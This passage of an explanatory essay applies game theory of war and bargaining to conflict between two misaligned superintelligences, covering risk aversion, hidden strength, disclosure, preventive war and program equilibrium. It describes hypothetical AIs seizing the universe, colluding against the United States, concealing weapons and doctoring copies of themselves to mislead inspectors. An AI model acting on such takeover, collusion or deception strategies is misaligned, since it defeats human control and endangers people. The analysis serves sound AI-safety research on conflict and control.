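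Third parties have a similar effect. Suppose a war has a 0.1 chance of destroying both systems, and another 0.1 chance of weakening them so much that humans or a third AI system can defeat the survivor. The range is again 0.2 wide. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the two misaligned systems cooperate at first because each alone would probably end up powerless against the United States.

The delay caused by a war matters mainly to impatient agents. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach over billions of years, so a patient agent would lose only a few billionths of the prize to the delay from a ten-year war. An agent that discounts the future by 1% a year would lose nearly 10% of the prize's value from the same delay.

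For a patient agent with very large aims, then, the choice between fighting and a deal depends almost entirely on the chance that neither side wins. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance for a war between superintelligences, and the figures here are only illustrations.

### How attitudes to risk change the range

The agents in these examples are risk-neutral, so they value half the universe for certain as much as an even chance of all of it. A risk-averse agent prefers the certain half, so two risk-averse agents have a bargaining range even if war wastes no resources.

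For example, suppose each side's utility is the square root of its share, so that the first quarter of the universe is worth as much as the other three quarters. To A, a 0.6 chance of winning everything is worth the same as a guaranteed share of 0.36. To B, a 0.4 chance of winning everything is worth the same as a guaranteed share of 0.16. Any split that gives A between 0.36 and 0.84 is therefore better for both sides than fighting.

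The table compares this with risk-neutral agents, whose utility equals their share, x, and with risk-loving agents, whose utility is x². In every row, A wins 60% of the wars that don't destroy both sides, and war does no other damage.

| Utility of a share x | Chance of mutual ruin | Lowest share A accepts | Highest share B lets A have |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| x | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
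| √x | 0 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| √x | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| x² | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| x² | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

With a 20% chance of mutual ruin, the risk-loving agents cannot agree on any division, because A insists on more than B will give. That chance would have to be nearly 50% for any guaranteed split to satisfy both.

Some agents could be far more risk-averse than the square root implies. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, proposes training AI systems to value additional resources less the more they have, so that humans could pay a misaligned system not to rebel. In its main example, the AI's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. This AI would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the whole universe. If A and B both had this utility function, with p = 0.6 and no war costs, A would settle for about $92 and B for about $51,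 so almost any division of the universe would be better for both than war.

Extreme risk aversion removes the problem of finding an acceptable split but makes trust a more serious problem, because such agents care much more about whether a deal will hold than about how large their share is. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war but sees only a 55% chance that B would keep a deal, and a broken deal would leave A with nothing. A will then fight no matter how much B offers.

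Whether a misaligned superintelligence would be risk-averse may depend on how much of the universe it needs to achieve its goal. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk based mostly on Carl Shulman's work, Salamon considers AIs that want as many copies of some genome as possible, up to a limit. An AI that can reach the limit with a trillionth of the universe prefers getting that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of getting everything, but an AI that needs the whole universe to reach the limit prefers the 10% chance.

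If the limit is far beyond what the universe could hold, the AI may care mostly about a tiny chance that unknown physics would give it access to vastly more resources. It would then want resources for physics experiments. Doubling its resources wouldn't double what it could learn from the experiments, so the AI might be fairly risk-averse. Salamon suggests that most AI designs might value extra resources less the more they already have.

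The AI Futures Project takes a different view in its scenario, where two misaligned systems are closer to risk-neutral than most humans and consider control of whole galaxies worth the risk of annihilation. The aligned American system is risk-averse, like the people it represents, and also wants to avoid the death and destruction of war. The misaligned pair would probably lose an all-out conflict, yet they negotiate rights to three quarters of space because they are more willing to risk one. The American side accepts because it would rather have a guaranteed quarter than fight.

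These arguments are about hypothetical goals, not measurements of AI systems. Forethought gives a reason to think risk aversion would survive reflection. Agents with its recommended utility function satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, so nobody could exploit them with a series of bets that is sure to lose. But Forethought accepts that an AI trained on small gambles might behave differently when it has a real chance of taking over the world.

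### Prizes that cannot be divided

An agent may also need a minimum amount of resources for its goal. Suppose A values any share of at least 80% at 1 and anything less at 0. It will reject an even split if it has any chance of winning a war. Let B be risk-neutral, with p = 0.6 and a 0.2 chance of mutual ruin as before. War is worth 0.32 to B, so B won't settle for the 20% that A could leave it, and no fixed division is acceptable to both.

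They could still agree to a lottery in which A gets 80% with probability q and nothing otherwise, while B gets the rest. A prefers this to war if q is above 0.48. B's expected share is 1 − 0.8q, so B also prefers it if q is below 0.85. With q = 0.6, A's chance of getting what it wants is 0.6, compared with 0.48 in a war, and B's expected share is 0.52, compared with 0.32.

For A, the universe is in effect an indivisible prize. Fearon accepts that such prizes could in principle cause war but doubts that they often do. Most disputes involve several issues, so a side that gives way on one can gain on another. States can also pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. If only two outcomes are possible, the sides can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

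The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. In theory the candidates could have taken turns on it, but this would have broken too many conventions to be politically possible. Fearon concludes that domestic politics is usually a bigger obstacle to compromise than the nature of the prize.

Superintelligences would not have to follow those conventions, so they might find it easier to take turns or draw lots. But side payments do not help if a system wants something no payment can replace, such as being the only superintelligence.

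Powell argues that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war. A war over such a prize is already a lottery, but a destructive one. Both sides, even if they are risk-loving, would do better with a lottery at the same odds and no fighting. In the example with a 0.2 chance of mutual ruin, replacing war with a 60–40 lottery for the whole prize raises A's chance of winning from 0.48 to 0.6 and B's from 0.32 to 0.4.

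If two sides settle a dispute by lottery, the loser may fight anyway. Powell compares such a lottery to binding arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. A lottery over which of two superintelligences survives would need an especially strong commitment, since the loser would have to accept its own destruction.

### What can still cause a war

Fearon examines five common explanations for war between rational states. Three are the absence of a world government, expected gains that exceed expected costs, and fear of a rising rival. He argues that none of these, as usually stated, explains why the states can't find a deal that both prefer. The other two are misjudging an opponent's willingness to fight and disagreeing about relative strength. Such mistakes can prevent a deal, but it is unclear why the states don't correct them by talking.

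Fearon identifies two main causes of war: private information that states have reasons to misrepresent, and commitment problems. He sets aside wars that begin because leaders are irrational, or because they enjoy the benefits while others suffer the losses. The second problem could arise in an AI system whose many copies have separate interests, but not in one that acts as a single agent.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton extends this analysis to advanced AI systems and defines costly conflict as any outcome that is worse for every agent involved than some alternative. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly defines conflict as a Pareto-inefficient outcome between agents whose interests partly overlap. Neither definition requires violence, so a wasteful arms race would count.

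According to Clifton, expected-utility maximizers can end up in costly conflict in six ways. Four of these are possible even if each side knows the other's strategy, apart from any private information, and responds to it as well as it can:

- At least one side has private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and is unable or unwilling to disclose it.
- The sides cannot credibly commit to a peaceful settlement.
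- The prize is indivisible and they have no way to settle the matter by lottery.
- They get stuck in a bad pattern of behavior although a better one is available. For example, two hunters may each chase a hare because each expects the other not to help hunt a stag. Clifton thinks this is unlikely.

The remaining two involve uncertainty about the other side's strategy:

- Both sides hope for a peaceful outcome but fail to coordinate on one. For instance, each may commit itself to a demand in the belief that the other will probably give way.
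- One side refuses to cooperate because it fears that its rival punishes cooperation. Clifton considers this implausible but cannot rule it out.

Clifton argues informally that this list is complete, apart from a few implausible edge cases. The argument draws on a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues about agents that know all the relevant facts, can make conditional commitments and can base their choices on a shared random draw. Such agents can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. So if nothing is hidden and war is still unavoidable, the two sides must be unable to make such commitments or to use a shared random draw. Even perfect commitment and disclosure would not prevent every war, because the two sides could still commit to incompatible demands.

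The six causes apply only when some alternative to war would have been better for everyone. An agent may not see war as a loss at all if it values its rival's failure as an end in itself, or if it would rather punish its rival forever than accept anything less than its preferred settlement. Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely, but milder versions would also narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, as a love of risk does.

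## War caused by hidden strength and hidden aims

Two rivals can both prefer a deal to war and still fight, because neither knows exactly which deals the other would accept. Since they could share this information by talking, Fearon argues that an explanation of war must also show why one side would hide the truth or why the other would not believe it.

Fearon borrows the economist John Harsanyi's principle that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of an uncertain event. If they disagree about who would win a war, at least one of them must know something the other doesn't. Analysts with the same facts may still disagree because wars are complicated, but Fearon treats such disagreement as a result of their limited reasoning.

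The hidden fact may be about a side's strength, such as a secret weapon or plan of attack. It may also be about the side's aims, meaning how much it wants the prize and how much it minds the losses from a war. For an AI system, these aims include its attitude to risk and how much of the universe its goal requires.

### A tough offer as a gamble

Suppose A makes B one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. B is either weak or strong, and only B knows which. A beats a weak B with probability 0.8 and a strong B with probability 0.4, and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. War is then worth 0.1 to a weak B and 0.5 to a strong one.

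A can play safe by offering B 0.5. B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 0.5. Or A can make a tough offer of 0.1. A weak B accepts, which leaves A with 0.9, but a strong B fights, and a war against a strong B is worth only 0.3 to A. If q is the chance that B is strong, the tough offer is worth

0.9(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.9 − 0.6q.

The tough offer is worth more than 0.5 to A whenever q is below two thirds. If q is one half, it is worth 0.6, so A makes the offer and accepts an even chance of war.

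If war comes, A will wish it had played safe, but the offer was still the best choice given what A knew. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, thinks many people overlook this distinction. Some deal would have left both sides better off than war, but the best strategy beforehand may still carry some risk of war.

A similar example appears in the work of DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, with a general formula. A gambles if q is below

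(s − w) / (s − w + a + b),

where s and w are the chances that a strong and a weak B would win, and a and b are the two sides' costs of war. The cheaper the war, the more often A gambles. If war costs each side 0.01 instead of 0.1, A makes the tough offer unless it is more than 95% sure that B is strong. That is bad news for agents with very large aims, because physical damage costs them so little.

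Hidden aims can also cause war, even when both sides agree on the odds of victory. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.6 and that A would lose 0.1 from fighting, whoever wins. A doesn't know whether B is reluctant to fight (it would lose 0.3) or willing (it would lose 0.05). A reluctant B would settle for 0.1, while a willing one would want 0.35. If A offers 0.35, B accepts either way and A keeps 0.65. If A offers 0.1, it keeps 0.9 if B is reluctant, but if B is willing they fight a war worth 0.5 to A. A therefore does better on average by making the lower offer and risking war if the chance that B is willing is below 62.5%.

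Secrecy about aims can also waste resources without a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss an auction in which two firms bid for a good and both pay their bids, whoever wins. The good is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to each firm, and only that firm knows the amount. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither firm gains by changing alone), each firm keeps its value secret and bids half the square of that value. On average, the two bids add up to a third, half of what the good is worth to the winner. Two AI systems that build up weapons to claim the same region could waste resources similarly.

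### Talk, signals and proof

A learns nothing if B announces that it is strong, because a weak B would make the same announcement. Being taken for strong could get a weak B 0.5 instead of 0.1. The risk of war is therefore the same as if B had kept quiet. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. According to Fearon, this did little to change the minds of German leaders, whose foreign secretary had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

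An action is more convincing than an announcement if a weak side would be afraid to take it. Mobilizing an army, for example, is informative because it creates a real risk of war, so such signals can make war more likely. Fearon adds that a rising state may even start a war to show that it is stronger than others think.

Proof would be better still, but giving it can destroy the strength it proves. Suppose B is strong because it has found a flaw in the software that runs A's data centers. If B shows A the flaw, A fixes it. B is now weak, and war is worth 0.1 to it instead of 0.5. Revealing a new weapon design causes the same problem if A can then build a countermeasure.

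Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and had used it to plan an effective offensive. Fearon notes that most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But Russia had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining the plan could have ruined it.

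### Full disclosure

Suppose that B can prove its strength without losing any of it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why sellers who can prove the quality of their goods tend to do so by choice. The seller with the best goods provides proof. Buyers conclude that everyone else has something worse, so the seller with the second-best goods gains by providing proof too, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. If unravelling works between rivals, a strong B lets A inspect it, A treats any B that refuses as weak, and A always knows which offer to make.

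Unravelling requires more than the ability to provide proof:

- A must know that B has this ability. Otherwise silence may only mean that B has no proof to give.
- Providing proof must cost B little and must not make it easier to defeat.
- B must gain something by being believed.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also cite a result that guarantees full unravelling as long as there is no cycle of types in which each wants to be mistaken for the next. A weak system may want to look strong to get a better offer. If a strong system also wants to look weak so that it can strike by surprise, the two form such a cycle and the guarantee no longer applies.

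The last condition on the list fails in the example above. Once A knows that B is strong, it offers B exactly 0.5, which is what B expects from war. Because A makes the offer, it keeps all of the 0.2 that peace saves. A strong B therefore gains nothing by revealing its strength, and even a slight disadvantage is enough to stop it from doing so.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games with this feature, where the informed side gets only its fallback once the other side knows everything. It finds that in some equilibria the informed side does worse than if it could not disclose anything. This can happen to a weak B. If q is 0.8 and B cannot disclose anything, A plays safe and a weak B gets 0.5. If B can disclose and A expects any strong B to prove its strength, a silent B gets only 0.1.

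DiGiovanni and Clifton add to their example a secret weak point in B, which is in one of two places. A would gain by striking the right place but lose more by striking the wrong one, so it doesn't strike while it has to guess. Inspectors who measure B's strength would also find the weak point. Suppose B would lose 0.15 from a strike on it. A strong B that admits the inspectors ends up with 0.35, so it prefers a war worth 0.5. Since both a strong and a weak B refuse inspection, A learns nothing about B's strength from a refusal.

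If B could reveal its strength without revealing the weak point, ordinary disclosure would be enough. But such selective disclosure may be difficult for an AI system. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a neural network may have no cleanly separate parts, so a system that reveals its parameters to prove one thing may expose everything else.

### Conditional disclosure

B could instead agree to reveal its secrets only if A first binds itself to a deal. For instance, A could commit to giving B 0.51 if B proves it is strong, offering 0.1 otherwise, and never using what it learns against B. A strong B then does slightly better than it would in a war. With q at one half, A can expect 0.695, compared with 0.6 from the tough offer. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, A commits to a split that matches the odds, which would give a strong B 0.6.

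A general theorem covers such arrangements. Each side submits a rule that can depend on the other side's rule. If the rules match, both sides reveal their private information and carry out the deal. If they don't, the side that kept to the plan withholds its private information and punishes the other. Any achievable outcome, including one in which neither side wastes anything on war, can then be an equilibrium as long as it gives each side at least what it could expect if the other were trying to punish it.

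The theorem requires a lot:

- Whatever a side discloses must be true, so neither can fake evidence.
- Each side can bind itself to its rule, including any promise not to exploit what it learns.
- Each can make its own rule depend on the other's, which in practice means being able to read and understand it.
- If the deal involves a lottery, both see the same random signal.
- Both start from the same probabilities about what the other might be hiding.

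Even then, the theorem shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. Many deals can satisfy it, and the two sides may not choose the same one.

Rules that cooperate only with an exact match are also brittle. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore describe programs that check what the other program would do. Two such programs could keep checking each other forever, so each has a small chance of disclosing and cooperating without checking. A cheat could exploit this, but by their formula, if the chance is 1%, the expected gain from cheating is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

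In a later version of the paper, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no present AI system or human institution has the necessary transparency and power to commit. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly says that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton also doubt that independently trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. Rival companies racing to build the first superintelligence are unlikely to have coordinated like this, although their systems might manage some of it themselves later.

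### Inspecting copies

A system that shares its source code to prove its intentions may also reveal its secrets. Clifton suggests that the two systems could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other and report back only what the originals need to reach a deal. The copies might compare every hidden weapon on both sides but report only B's 60% chance of winning.

In the 2023 paper's proposal, the copies would run in a secure box, where they could read each other's full code but not act on the outside world. If a copy tried to send out information that the other side had not agreed to disclose, the box would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton stress that this needs no arbitrator, because the systems and their copies make all the decisions. They suggest that existing methods for computing on data that stays secret might help build the box.

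Both sides would have to trust the box, which would be hard because either could gain by planting a flaw in it. The copies would have to be faithful, and the originals would have to act on the result. The copies would also need accurate information about things outside the code, since much of a system's strength may lie in its chips, factories and hidden backups. A copy can report what it remembers about them, but its code doesn't show whether those memories are true.

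Even a single number can reveal too much. If A thought it had an 80% chance of winning and the box reports 40%, A knows it has missed something important and can start looking for it. The deal would have to take effect before A had time to find and fix the flaw.

### A mock war

The two systems could also avoid fighting by dividing the prize according to each side's chance of winning. DiGiovanni calls this a "mock fight" deal and objects that each side may suspect the other of bluffing about its chances, with no objective way to check them. To address this, the two systems could simulate the war, or fight a small real one over, say, 1% of what they own, and accept the result as binding for everything.

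A simulation needs accurate data about both sides, so it brings back the problem of disclosure. It could run inside the secure box, but only if the two sides agreed on how to model weapons that nobody had used. A small real war tests real weapons and is harder to fake, but it also reveals those weapons, and each side's odds of winning may differ from its odds in a full war. For example, a flaw that would shut down all of A's data centers at once is worth little in a contest over one of them. If the loser isn't bound by the result, both sides also have a reason to save their best weapons for the war that might follow.

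A may not want a mock war even if all of this works. If the contest uses almost no resources and has the same odds as a real war, it is worth about 0.8 − 0.4q to A. That is more than A expects from either the safe offer or the tough one only if q is between about 0.5 and 0.75. When B is probably weak, A does better with the tough offer, because a weak B would settle for 0.1 but would get 0.2 on average from the contest.

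A could improve the terms by demanding a sixth of the prize before the contest for the rest. A strong B would still get 0.5 on average, just enough to make it agree. A would now prefer the contest to a real war whenever q is above 0.25, but would still risk war if q were lower.

### Would superintelligences agree on the odds?

Some people expect superintelligences to solve these problems easily. They argue that rational agents go to war only if they disagree about the odds, so at least one side must be making a harmful mistake. Sufficiently intelligent agents would notice this, pool what they know, arrive at the same estimate and divide the resources accordingly instead of fighting.

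DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds arguments of this kind overconfident. Agreement about the odds isn't always enough to prevent war, as the example with hidden aims shows. Harsanyi's principle doesn't guarantee agreement either, because it assumes that the agents would interpret the same evidence in the same way, and two separately trained systems might not. Superintelligences would be much better than human generals at predicting a given war, but each would also face a much less predictable enemy.

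Pooling information may be hardest soon after takeoff. Clifton considers systems that cannot inspect each other's workings but could design more transparent successors. If designing a successor takes time, a system that does so may fall dangerously far behind. For example, if capability doubles every week, a leader that stops improving for one week to make itself readable loses half of its advantage. Clifton also suggests that early systems might be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect a rival or redesign themselves. A fast takeoff would shorten this early period, but a system with a narrow lead would be under pressure to attack before the period ended.

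Clifton also worries that no short description may capture how willing a system is to fight. Finding out might require simulating what it would do in many different situations, which would take a lot of compute. Clifton has in mind complex AI civilizations in the far future, so the objection is weaker for two systems a few weeks after takeoff. But even then, A might need a complete working copy of B to run the simulations, and B has good reason not to provide one.

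B could also doctor the copy by deleting its memory of a secret weapon or giving it memories of an arsenal that doesn't exist. The copy would then mislead A without knowing it. Or B could hand over a peaceful program while a different one controls its weapons. DiGiovanni and Clifton list this as an obstacle to their own proposal, which requires a system to show that the code it shares governs its behavior. To check that, A would need access to the machines B runs on and some assurance that B has no others.

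## War caused by shifting power and unenforceable promises

Two rivals could know everything about each other's strength and aims and still fight. Powell's example is Britain before the Second World War. During the 1930s, British leaders did not know how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions, hoping these would be enough. By 1939 they knew much more, and they went to war because nothing they were willing to give would have satisfied him. Powell thinks the underlying cause of such wars is often a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

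### Preventive war

A side that expects to grow weaker may start a war while it is still strong, which is called a preventive war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon and Powell model the problem with many rounds of bargaining, but two rounds are enough to show how it works.

Suppose A is ahead of B, but B is catching up. They divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes both prizes. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A's chance of winning a war is 0.9 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second.

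If A attacks now, it can expect 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, and B can expect 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1. Both would do better with a deal that gave A 1.8 and B 0.2. For A to get 1.8, B would have to give up the whole prize in the first period and 0.8 of it in the second. But by then B could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 0.2. The most A can count on in the second period is 0.4, so A attacks, because the best peace would give it only 1.4 in total, less than the 1.7 it expects from war.

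If A's chance of winning instead falls only to 0.7, B could expect just 0.2 from a war in the second period, so A could keep up to 0.8. Peace is then worth up to 1.8 to A, and a deal is possible. A attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 0.6.

Powell's general condition for this kind of war is that, from one period to the next, the amount the rising side could get by fighting grows by more than the war would waste. Bargaining then breaks down. In the first case, that amount grows by 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6, and the war wastes 0.2, so A attacks. In the second case, it grows by only 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2, so the condition isn't met.

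This kind of war can happen even when neither side has made a mistake and both agree about the odds. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights to avoid the poor deal it would have to accept once its rival is strong, even if it expects no later attack. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about growing Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. He doubts that this fear alone caused the war, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk one.

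A smaller shift can cause war when more of the prize lies in the future. With three periods instead of two, a fall in A's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.7 is enough, because war is worth 2.6 to A and the best peace only 2.5. If both sides are very patient and war destroys a fraction d of everything, Powell's condition is that the fall exceeds d / (1 − d), which is 11 percentage points if d is 0.1 and 25 if d is 0.2. For risk-neutral agents, d can also stand for the chance that war destroys both sides.

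This limit applies to superintelligences with very large aims. A rising state can compensate a slowly declining one along the way. But if the declining superintelligence wants whole galaxies, even Earth's entire output for a few months is worth almost nothing to it, so B has little to offer now in return for what it will take later.

### Who declines during a takeoff

A large shift in power between states usually takes decades. Between two superintelligences in a fast takeoff, it could take weeks, and either system might be the one losing power. The table assumes that one system has a three-week lead and that the odds of winning depend on the ratio of the two systems' capabilities, with m = 1 in the formula that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest.

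| What happens | Leader's chance of winning before | After | Who declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep doubling every week | 89% | 89% | Neither |
| Doubling time drops from 4 weeks to 1 | 63% | 89% | Laggard |
| Doubling time rises from 1 week to 4 | 89% | 63% | Leader |
| Both reach the same ceiling | 89% | 50% | Leader |
| Laggard steals the leader's weights and has as many chips | 89% | 50% | Leader |

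If a war has a 20% chance of destroying both systems, a fall of more than 25 points in one side's chance of winning is enough to cause it. Every shift in the table is larger than that, though two are only 26 points. In the second row, a laggard with a 37% chance of winning would attack a stronger rival because its chance will soon fall to 11%. In the fourth row, the leader's chance falls to 80% one week after the leader reaches the ceiling, 67% after two weeks and 50% after three.

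The leader could face an even sharper drop in relative power when the laggard completes its defence, since an attack that would have succeeded one day might fail the next. Both systems may also believe they are in decline, if the leader expects growth to stall soon and the laggard expects it to speed up.

### The advantage of striking first

Fearon illustrates a related problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often punish a cheat later, but a gunslinger killed by a shot in the back can't retaliate.

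Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 1, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does. A surprise attack is then worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to A and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B, so a deal would have to give them 1.2 in total to satisfy both. In general, no deal holds if the advantage of striking first (here 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4) exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting (here 0.2).

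Both would still be better off with a deal they could enforce, because only one can strike first. If each is equally likely to strike first, A wins 60% of the time, and war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A 60–40 split would give both more than war would.

Powell sees this as another shift in power. If A negotiates instead of attacking, B can strike first, and A's chance of winning drops from 0.8 to 0.4. The mechanism is the same as in preventive war, except that opening talks causes the decline.

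Not every advantage for attackers has this effect. According to Fearon, if attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range of possible deals shrinks but no commitment problem arises. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely, sides that care most about survival may even become more cautious.

Fearon also doubts that the pure form of the problem has caused many wars. In July 1914, European leaders believed strongly in striking first, but their countries had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. This precedent is less reassuring when applied to two new superintelligences, which would have no history of peace and might have invented their weapons a few days earlier.

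Anything that lets a system survive a surprise attack makes peace easier to keep. Suppose both systems hide enough copies of themselves that A's chance of winning is 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.55 if B does. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, an attack is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 to A and 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 to B. Neither gains by attacking if a deal gives A between 0.55 and 0.65 of the total and B the rest.

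### States with a rival close to superintelligence

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (Delaney, 2025) applies Fearon's analysis to governments. Private information is part of the problem, because satellite images can show how large a rival's data centers are but not which algorithms run in them. Delaney is more worried about commitment. States normally have some reason to keep their treaties, since other countries can punish them if they don't. But other countries couldn't punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage, so they couldn't rely on its earlier promises.

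Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone has a better than even chance of gaining such an advantage. Its rivals might accept a guaranteed share of the resulting wealth. Without a guarantee, they have a reason to attack before the country succeeds.

One reader of the essay put the chance below 10%, arguing that it would be very hard to destroy a nuclear power's ability to retaliate and hard for AI to surpass the best human hackers. The hacking argument is weaker now that AI models can take over a hardened simulated network unaided, but the retaliation argument is stronger because nuclear retaliation does not depend on software alone.

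This disagreement can determine whether attacking is better than waiting. For example, two equal states might each hold half of a prize worth 1. War now would be worth 0.5 to each, minus its losses from the fighting. A state that waits loses everything with probability q and otherwise keeps its half, so waiting is worth 0.5(1 − q). If each side would lose 0.1 from fighting, attacking is better when q is above 20%, which it is on Delaney's estimate but not on the reader's. If each would lose 0.3, as it easily might in a nuclear war, q has to be above 60%.

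The central argument also applies to the AI systems themselves. Once the leader can defeat the laggard at no risk, only an irreversible commitment would stop it from breaking its promises. The laggard may be more vulnerable than a nuclear state, because it has no submarines of its own and may not yet have another way to retaliate.

Delaney's proposed remedies apply less well to two misaligned superintelligences. One is better lie detection, to show whether leaders mean to keep their treaties. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is inspecting its code. Another remedy is to build AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. This assumes that developers can control what the system values, which they have failed to do if both systems are misaligned.

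### Giving away the source of strength

A rising side can sometimes prevent a war by giving up part of its new strength. When one European power gained territory, the others by diplomatic custom expected to gain some too, and Fearon interprets the custom in this way. In the two-period example, B could hand over enough chips to keep A's chance of winning above 0.6. A leader that discovers a better training method could share it with a frightened laggard.

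Such transfers can also backfire, because they can strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad, because the Finns expected him to use them to demand more. War followed. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which the two sides avoid war as long as each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. A sudden jump in the odds can cause war, but in Powell's version the jump has to be at least d / (1 − d) to make war certain.

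B could hand over chips gradually, a thousand at a time, but an idea for a decisive weapon is harder to transfer in parts. A would also have to check that B had no hidden chips and was not making up for the loss with better algorithms.

### Agreements written in code

Programs may be able to make promises that states cannot. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual test case, and the problem of surprise attack can take the same form. Suppose a side wins with probability 0.8 if only it strikes, and each side wins with probability 0.5 if both strike at once. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and peace gives each side half of the prize. The table lists A's payoff first.

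| | B holds fire | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds fire | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.7 |
| A strikes | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by striking, and the same is true for B. Both therefore strike and get 0.4 each, although they could have had 0.5 each if neither had struck.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before acting. Suppose A submits this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold fire. Otherwise, strike." If B submits the same program, both hold fire and get 0.5. If B submits anything else, A's program strikes, and B gets at most 0.4. Neither side can gain by switching, so peace is an equilibrium even though the two meet only once.

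Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If B's program always strikes, A can do no better than strike too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that readable code makes cooperation possible in this game but does not rule out mutual defection.

Exact matching is brittle here, as it is for disclosure rules, because one extra space in a program would make the match fail and start a war. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the matching test with a proof. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

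Two FairBots cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let C be the statement "both programs cooperate". If there is a proof of C, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so C will be true. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove that if C is provable, then C is true. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system of logic can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. So a proof of C exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. As long as the logic is sound, nobody can exploit a FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

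Barasz and colleagues prefer a variant called PrudentBot, which also defects against programs that cooperate with everyone. A superintelligence that is peaceful no matter what its rival does could therefore invite an attack.

Real systems can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that the result still holds when each program checks only proofs up to some large maximum length. When they asked roughly 100 computer scientists what two such programs would do, around 95% wrongly guessed that both would defect. A program that seems nicer, because it cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, ends up defecting against its own copy. Cooperation is also possible under some uncertainty. If each program can prove that the other cooperates with probability 99%, and then does so itself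 with that probability, both cooperate at least 98% of the time.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that doesn't use proofs. Like the programs that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, it simulates its rival but sometimes cooperates without checking. If it does so 1% of the time, the chain of simulations within simulations ends after about 100 steps on average.

All of these programs require code that the other side can analyze. Critch and colleagues note that a program that requires proof will not cooperate with a system whose code is tangled, even if that system has peaceful intentions. In a 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), people submitted programs that could read each other's code, but analysis was so unreliable that the top finishers did not use it. The tools have since improved, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports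 an automated method that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs in the proof-checking language Lean. But those programs are short and written for this purpose, unlike a large neural network.

### Conditional commitments in general

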